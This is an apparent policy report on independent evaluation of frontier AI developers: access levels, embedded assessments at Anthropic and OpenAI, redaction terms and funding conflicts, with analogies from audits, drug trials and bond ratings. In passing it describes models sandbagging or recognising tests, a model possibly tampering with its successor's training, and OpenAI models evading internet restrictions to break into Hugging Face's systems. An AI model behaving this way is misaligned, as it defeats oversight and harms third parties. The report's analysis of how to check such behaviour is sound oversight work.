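Reporting these details takes little extra work because the evaluator needs most of them to run the test. Epoch's page for SWE-bench Verified already gives much of this information, including the token limits, the reasons for leaving out 16 tasks and a dated list of changes. The developer should also publish the result for each question so that an outsider can make a paired comparison.

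An outsider who repeats the run can check most of these details, but not how many other runs the developer made and did not report. The developer can make that easier to check by telling an outsider in advance how many runs it plans and which one will count. If it has already picked the best of many runs, it can run the chosen model once more and publish the new score instead, because that score was not selected for being high.

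## What the evaluator may see and publish

An outside evaluator can answer some questions about a test only with access to the developer's records, such as how many runs the developer made before choosing one to publish, or what its training data contained. The evaluator can publish the answers only if its contract allows it.

### Four levels of access

With the lowest level of access, the evaluator uses the same model as everyone else. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba this way in 2025, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists those tests as having no company involvement. The evaluator needs nobody's permission to publish, but the results only support claims about the released model.

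The next level of access is to a model that the developer hasn't released yet. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during development. Some testers also got versions with fewer safeguards, or could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This reasoning can reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly because it detects a test. Tests like these support claims about what a model can do before customers get it, as long as the released version is the same as the tested one, which was not the case with o3.

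A third level of access adds the developer's internal models and private information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and told METR how the company used and monitored AI. METR could test the models itself, but its account of the companies' practices relied more on what they chose to tell it.

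The deepest level of access is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, compare this access to that of employees who do similar risk assessments. They date the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. METR has since done similar work at OpenAI, and its embedded testers found previously unknown weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring of AI agents. An evaluator with this access can support a claim that a safeguard works in practice, because it can try the safeguard instead of reading a description of it.

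Suppose the hospital from the pharmacy example suspects that the company published the best of many runs. As a customer, it can't find out. With a pre-release copy, it could measure the model's usual score, but that would show only that 80% was unusually high. The company might say in reply to written questions that it had made three runs, but the hospital couldn't check the answer. An embedded evaluator could count the runs in the company's logs and ask the engineers whether the logs were complete.

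The evaluation group Apollo Research makes the general case for the deepest level in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo gives three reasons why this isn't enough:

- Some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using a model internally, which can be long before release. A model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor.
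- Many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model. A test of the model alone can't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, or what staff do when it raises an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

Access is only part of what makes an audit convincing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that express how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous checking that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. An embedded assessment doesn't automatically rank high, because a dishonest developer could still hide a great deal if the assessment lasts six weeks and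 the developer picks the records.

### What limited access cost the Hugging Face investigation

In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

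METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the incident in July and August. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These limits weakened the investigation. Investigators who can't query a model can read what it did, but they can't repeat the situation with one detail changed to learn why the model acted that way or how often it would do so again. Without direct access to infrastructure data, they also can't easily check whether the records they received are complete. With more time, the investigators could have read more of the material themselves.

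### The promises and the open letter of September 2026

After the incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed with a similar promise on 12 September 2026.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They made five demands of the companies:

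1. **Independent evaluators.** A frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators.** They should have different expertise and be free to explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
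4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
5. **Access equal to that of highly privileged employees.** This includes the same systems and data as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

Signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Others, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, run evaluation organisations that would benefit if companies met the demands. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that OpenAI later admitted. This interest doesn't make the demands unreasonable, but it is a reason to examine them on their merits.

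The letter gives AEF-1 as an example of how such conditions could become standard. AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It helps readers mainly by giving evaluators a common format for reporting the terms they worked under. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI this way, and the Forum lists METR's Frontier Risk Report among the early adopters.

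### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

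OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's part, and Transluce gives the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire.

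| Agreement | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with "employee-like" access, company equipment and workspace | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose whether this affected its findings |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
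| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Misbehaviour in that run. METR sets the priorities within agreed limits | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request redactions. No results on internal-only models |
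| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The word "embedded" covers very different arrangements. Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Goodfire's work is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still find and fix important problems, but the public learns less from its work about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

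METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but it accepts access and free use of models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting is reasonable because people who work on site may come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for that reason, along with cooling-off periods, which restrict the jobs evaluators can take afterwards. But a company could use approval to keep out a known critic, so evaluators should publish how many people the company rejected and why.

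OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, because publishing that finding immediately is no more dangerous than publishing it a month later.

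If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if the other steps aren't enough. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This meets the letter's demand for contact with the board, but the committee is part of the organisation. Charnock and colleagues propose that especially serious unresolved concerns eventually go to a government body.

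Transluce's terms meet the letter's other demands less well. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact any "non-public information", which is much broader than the letter's list of protected interests. The published terms contain no protection against retaliation. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction, because the Hugging Face incident involved internal models. If Transluce found a similar danger in the internal model it is allowed to test, it could tell the board's committee but not the public.

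### Approval, redaction and attestation

The 2026 agreements still give evaluators more freedom to publish than OpenAI's earlier contracts did. In November 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it released require written approval before publication and treat the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An evaluator who thought the terms too strict therefore couldn't freely publish them.

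METR and Apollo did publish reports after such reviews, so OpenAI didn't use its approval right to block every report. But when a developer has that right, readers can't tell whether a missing report was never written or wasn't approved.

A redaction right is the developer's contractual power to have material removed from an evaluator's report before publication. It is weaker than an approval right because the report is still published. Its effect depends heavily on whether the evaluator may say that material was removed. Apollo calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement.

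Suppose the testing firm in the pharmacy example finds in the company's logs that 80% was the best of nine runs. An approval right would let the company suppress the whole report, while a redaction right would let it remove the logs and the number of runs. If the firm had meta-transparency rights, it could still write that the model usually scores below 80% and that the company had removed the main evidence for this. Without those rights, the firm would have to make the claim without support or drop it.

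Apollo's agreement is stricter about conversations. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned the nine runs over lunch, the firm would have to find them in the logs or ask the company to confirm them. If the company declined, the firm could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

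This rule prevents an evaluator from publishing a misunderstanding or one employee's guess as a fact about the company. It also gives the company some control over information that may not be written down anywhere, such as why a team ignored a warning. Readers will find a refusal to confirm hard to interpret, because the company might refuse if the statement is false, embarrassing or merely secret.

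### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and only two of the four evaluators seemed allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

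Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. Having to involve OpenAI first is especially awkward for an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have played down, because managers may learn of the conversation before it takes place.

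OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

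Both sides can be right, because they are comparing the programme with different things. It gives outsiders more than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did, and OpenAI wasn't forced to offer it, but it is less than Altman promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend a follow-up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, which might fulfil that promise, but they haven't settled the details.

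### Deep access with little published evidence

An evaluator with full access to a company could still misjudge it, and readers who see only the verdict would have no way to notice. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

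Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to just verify companies' claims, most of which are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should instead investigate the major questions themselves and publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Buck Shlegeris suggests almost the opposite, that companies should produce most of the facts and outsiders should mainly review them, although Cotra also wants companies to publish far more.

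Cotra gives three reasons for publishing evidence. First, competitors can copy a safety practice only if they know its details, and companies rarely share such details with each other privately. Second, scientists outside the companies, who gain less from fast progress than company staff do, can join the debate. Third, readers can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, a company can hire a lenient evaluator without anybody noticing.

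The Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, even though the investigators had limited access. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

METR had much deeper access in its next big investigation but published less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

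Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, since detailed evidence of how a company made its research faster could help a rival do the same. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it. Other scientists' opinions would have been particularly valuable here, but they couldn't see the evidence.

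Evaluators with deeper access are likely to publish less of their evidence, because more of what they see is secret. These two cases don't prove that this always happens, since the investigations had different subjects and involved different companies. Apollo is right that some questions can't be answered from outside, but Cotra is also right that an answer is worth less if nobody can check it. An evaluator can address both concerns by designing part of the work for publication from the start. For example, it could agree beforehand to publish the number of incidents it reviewed and how it classified them, even if the transcripts stay secret.

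### What an embedded evaluator has to lose

An embedded evaluator depends on the developer's permission, while an evaluator that tests a public model can keep working even if the developer is offended. The embedded evaluator may have trained staff, turned down other work and built its reputation on the basis of access that the company could withdraw, so it has a reason to soften its criticism even if nobody threatens it.

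Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

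METR's published reviews are the best available evidence on whether it withholds criticism of developers. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's.

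METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November, after receiving the deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic both before and after getting employee-like access, and the earlier criticism didn't stop Anthropic from granting it. That counts against a strong version of Gyges's argument, in which an embedded evaluator can't criticise its host at all. It is weaker evidence against a subtler influence, because readers can't see any criticisms that METR toned down or left out. Neither review accused Anthropic of running an unacceptable risk. The dependence would matter most when an evaluator has to make that accusation,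 and no published case has tested this.

The pressure may also be stronger in newer and smaller arrangements. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so its staff may be writing their report while Transluce and OpenAI negotiate the broader access planned for early 2027. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. That will help readers spot interference during the pilot, but they won't be able to tell whether hopes for the next agreement affected the report's wording.

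### Terms to settle before the work starts

An evaluator can reduce its dependence by agreeing on the length of access in advance. If a developer guarantees access for a year and can end it early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach, the evaluator risks much less by publishing a critical report in the third month. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Readers would also notice if these regular reports stopped. Having several evaluators helps too, because if the developer dismissed one, the others would still have access and could disclose the dismissal.

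Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer give evaluators any information they ask for, or a specific reason for refusing. This is better than a list of permitted documents, because an evaluator can't list documents it doesn't know exist. The contract should specify which employees the evaluator may speak to privately and how it may use what they say.

The contract should list the kinds of information the developer can remove before publication and set a deadline for the developer's review. It should let the evaluator publish the contract's terms, mark each redaction, and say whether a conclusion depends on removed evidence. An unredacted copy of the report should go to people who don't report to the managers responsible for the system. Charnock and colleagues would also have the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and its plan for doing so, and then report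 on its progress.

A reader who has only the finished report can check most of these points in a few minutes. The statement about redactions is the best place to start, because it may show that the main conclusion depends on evidence only the evaluator and the developer have seen. If the report has no such statement, the reader can ask the evaluator whether the developer removed anything and whether the contract allows the evaluator to answer.

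## Who paid for the evaluation

An evaluator can have good access and freedom to publish but still depend on the developer for its income. Developers publish system cards alongside major models to describe the tests they relied on. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 of these cards to the organisation responsible for it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166, or roughly two per card, were by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers funded some of the organisations that evaluated them. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

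This count includes only disclosed funding, so it may miss some payments by developers. It also starts from the developers' own documents, so it leaves out any outside test that no developer cited.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer agreed to take part or commissioned and paid for the work. Even when the law requires an evaluation, the developer may still choose the evaluator. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but under the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, each developer must "annually retain a third party", so it would hire its own auditor.

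### Fees, credits, shares and future work

A fee is only one of the ways in which an evaluator can depend on a developer:

| Tie | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The developer pays a firm to test its model | What share of the firm's income comes from this developer? |
| Computing credits | The developer covers the cost of running the model, as OpenAI does in Transluce's otherwise unpaid pilot | Could the evaluator finish without them? |
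| Grant or commission | The developer pays for a new test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath | Who owns the test, and what did the funder decide? |
| Equity | An evaluator's employee holds shares in the developer | Who would gain if the developer's value rose? |
| Other business | The evaluator also sells the developer advice or training data | Which contract is worth more? |
| Future work | The evaluator hopes for another contract, or its staff hope for jobs | Is anyone negotiating with the developer now? |

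*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) explains that equity is a likely problem because some people with the skills to evaluate AI used to work for AI companies, and they usually can't sell their shares for some time. Its example of an auditor doing other business with the company it audits is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

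The same payment can matter much more to a small evaluator than to a large one. If the pharmacy company pays $50,000 for its test, that is 1% of annual income for a firm that earns $5 million a year, but 50% for one that earns $100,000.

Some evaluators can avoid taking the developer's money because their tests are cheap. For *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a public research grant covered about $70 of model access. The paper's disclosure form is also a useful template. Authors must list funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models, whether or not they believe these ties affected the research.

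Disclosures should cover individuals as well as organisations. Messing, for example, discloses a salary from MLCommons, the non-profit whose safety benchmark the paper analyses. Messing also discloses shares in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, past jobs at Facebook and Twitter, and an accepted job offer from Google DeepMind. A reader who checked only who funded the paper would have missed the shares and the job offer.

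Readers also need to know what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, asks authors to state the funders' exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. In one of its examples the funders had no role in any of these, and in another the drug company Merck had a role in nearly all of them. An AI evaluation report could describe the funder's role in two sentences.

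### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on paid auditors was run in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could ban them for false reports, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, when the work at a typical textile factory cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

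Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system on 473 factories over two years. They picked about half of the factories at random and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per factory. The other factories paid about $480 on average.
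- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per factory and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

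| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned and paid the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% of factories exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Around three in ten factories in each group filed no audit report, and correcting for this lowers the estimated drop in false reports from 23 percentage points to 19.

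Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at the factories where they had the new terms, so the researchers had not simply hired more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had evidence that those readings were real.

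The experiment can't show how much of this was due to payment, because all four changes were made together. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and some changes would probably have done little alone. For example, a factory that could still choose its auditor could choose a lenient one even if somebody else paid.

Two results suggest that the checks and the bonuses mattered. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the previous trend. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, where they had not expected one. Neither comparison was randomised, but together they suggest that paying auditors from a central pool without the checks would have cut false reports by less than 80%.

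### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship, though less of it comes from experiments. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Cochrane rates the evidence for this as low quality. The review had too little data on harms to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

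Poor study quality doesn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and staff from knowing who got which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane concludes that the standard checks for bias miss something about industry studies.

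A company's trials may also succeed more often because it tests better drugs or compares them with weaker rivals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same combination of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For instance, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

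Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker was involved, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35. The drug's chance of being the best in its trial rose from 39% to 67%. Oostrom also counts a trial as sponsored if an author worked for the company or declared a tie to it, so the estimate covers more than direct payment.

Most of the effect came from selective publication. Sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dose and patients, but they were more likely to be published if the maker's drug had done well. Adding unpublished trials to the data reduced the effect. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

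This may explain why Cochrane's quality checks found so little. A reviewer can examine a published trial for poor methods, but can't tell from it that the company left two others unpublished. Similarly, a careful review of the pharmacy company's test would not reveal that it was the best of three.

Sponsorship can also affect decisions based on an evaluation. Oostrom roughly estimates that properly discounting sponsored results would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by about 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%.

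Two reviews found no clear effect of industry sponsorship, but neither is good evidence that it is harmless. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry involvement and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, so it could easily have missed one. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the ratio is 1.26, almost the same as Cochrane's average.

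### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit ratings provide the closest thing to a test of how who pays, by itself, affects an evaluation. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and borrowers with better grades pay less interest. Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

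*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. This saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a good rating.

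Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same period and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began charging borrowers. Borrowers that received more optimistic ratings also tended to be more profitable later. The paper attributes this to borrowers sharing more private information with an agency when they are its clients.

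Both explanations could be partly right. A borrower with a weak credit record has the most to gain from a lenient rating, but it may also have the most private information worth sharing. Better information less easily explains the link with higher fees. The same ambiguity arises when a developer offers an AI evaluator both money and deeper access, since either could lead to a more favourable report.

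Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that when investors pay, ratings are likely to favour the investors' positions. Similarly, a hospital that has spent millions on the pharmacy model might prefer an evaluation that justifies the purchase, while a rival developer would prefer an unfavourable one. In the credit study, the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the rating.

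### The evidence from AI is thin

For medical AI, there is one small comparison, in *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*. It pooled studies of software that finds broken bones in X-rays:

| | Studies | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | 4 | 94% (89 to 97) | 86% (83 to 90) |
| No industry funding | 11 | 89% (82 to 94) | 90% (87 to 93) |

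In the funded studies, the software found more fractures but raised more false alarms. A lower alert threshold would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't suggest that funding made the software look better overall. The intervals overlap, and the two groups of studies may have tested different products on different patients.

There appears to be no good study of whether payment changes the results of language model evaluations. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracks how many papers on language processing have an author from industry, but doesn't measure how that tie affects results. Gaps between developers' scores and outside reruns don't show the effect of payment either, because they compare results by who ran the test, not who paid for it. The argument that payment biases these evaluations therefore relies on analogy with other fields.

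The analogy fits some evaluations better than others. Anyone can rerun a developer-funded test of a released model on public questions, often for much less than the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage drug trial. That should discourage false scores, but a developer can still hide bad ones. An assessment of a developer's internal safeguards is more like a credit rating, because it relies on private information and judgement, and outsiders may not learn that it was wrong until there is a failure.

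The bias may sometimes favour a result that makes the model look dangerous. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about what a model can do attract attention for the evaluator and advertise the developer's technology. A developer may therefore be happier to fund and publicise a report that its model is dangerously good at hacking than one that its monitoring doesn't work.

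### Reputation and published methods

Paid evaluators can reply that their business depends on trust, as rating agencies did. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the agencies' argument that investors' confidence is too valuable to lose for any single fee. But the paper also cites evidence, including the study by Jiang and colleagues, that the way agencies charge affects their ratings on average.

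The argument from reputation also depends on who chooses the evaluator. In Gujarat, auditors had reputations to protect, but the factories hired them, and a reputation for leniency brought in more work. If a hospital accepts reports only from evaluators it trusts, a developer has to hire one of those, so being honest helps an evaluator get work. But a developer can keep trying evaluators until one approves its system if the hospital only wants a certificate. According to Kalkar and colleagues, banks did this before the 2008 financial crisis, going to another agency when one wouldn't give their securities the top rating.

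Reputation is a better check on evaluators who publish their methods, because readers can catch bias sooner. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are also a good sign, because they let readers check METR's reasoning. But publishing methods helps only when the evaluation itself is published. The drug trials suggest that the developer should also register each evaluation it commissions in a public list before the work begins. If the pharmacy company had registered three tests and published one, the hospital would know to ask about the other two.

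### Other ways to pay evaluators

A ban on contingent pay is the easiest reform to put in a contract. It prevents a developer from paying more for a good result or refusing to pay for a bad one. The minimum conditions that Dave and colleagues cite from the AI Evaluator Forum already cover contingent pay. Kalkar and colleagues would pay at fixed milestones, such as delivery of the evidence, and would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, which could tempt an evaluator to exaggerate. But such bans don't affect the next contract, which a disappointed developer can give to someone else. A badly written ban could also rule out bonuses for accuracy, which seem to have helped in Gujarat.

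If a third party assigns the evaluator, the evaluator doesn't depend on the developer to choose it for the next contract. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, developers would pay into a fund, and an independent committee would choose among qualified evaluators based on their plans, expertise and record. The developer could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but couldn't pick a replacement.

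This is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same job. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, Transluce studies models' internal workings and SecureBio assesses biological risks, so a committee may find only one suitable candidate. The committee can also have favourites, and an evaluator that annoyed it might lose work from every developer.

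Contributions to the fund could be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would then choose and pay the assessors. The main objection is that companies could stop contributing after a run of critical reports. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a similar problem. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

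A compulsory levy removes that choice. Kalkar and colleagues favour one, so that the companies creating the risk pay for checking it and taxpayers don't. They describe several existing arrangements that a levy could borrow from:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| US accounting oversight board | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | Oversight of auditors, whom the companies still hire |
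| US drug review fees | Drug companies, by law since 1992 | Government review of trial results |
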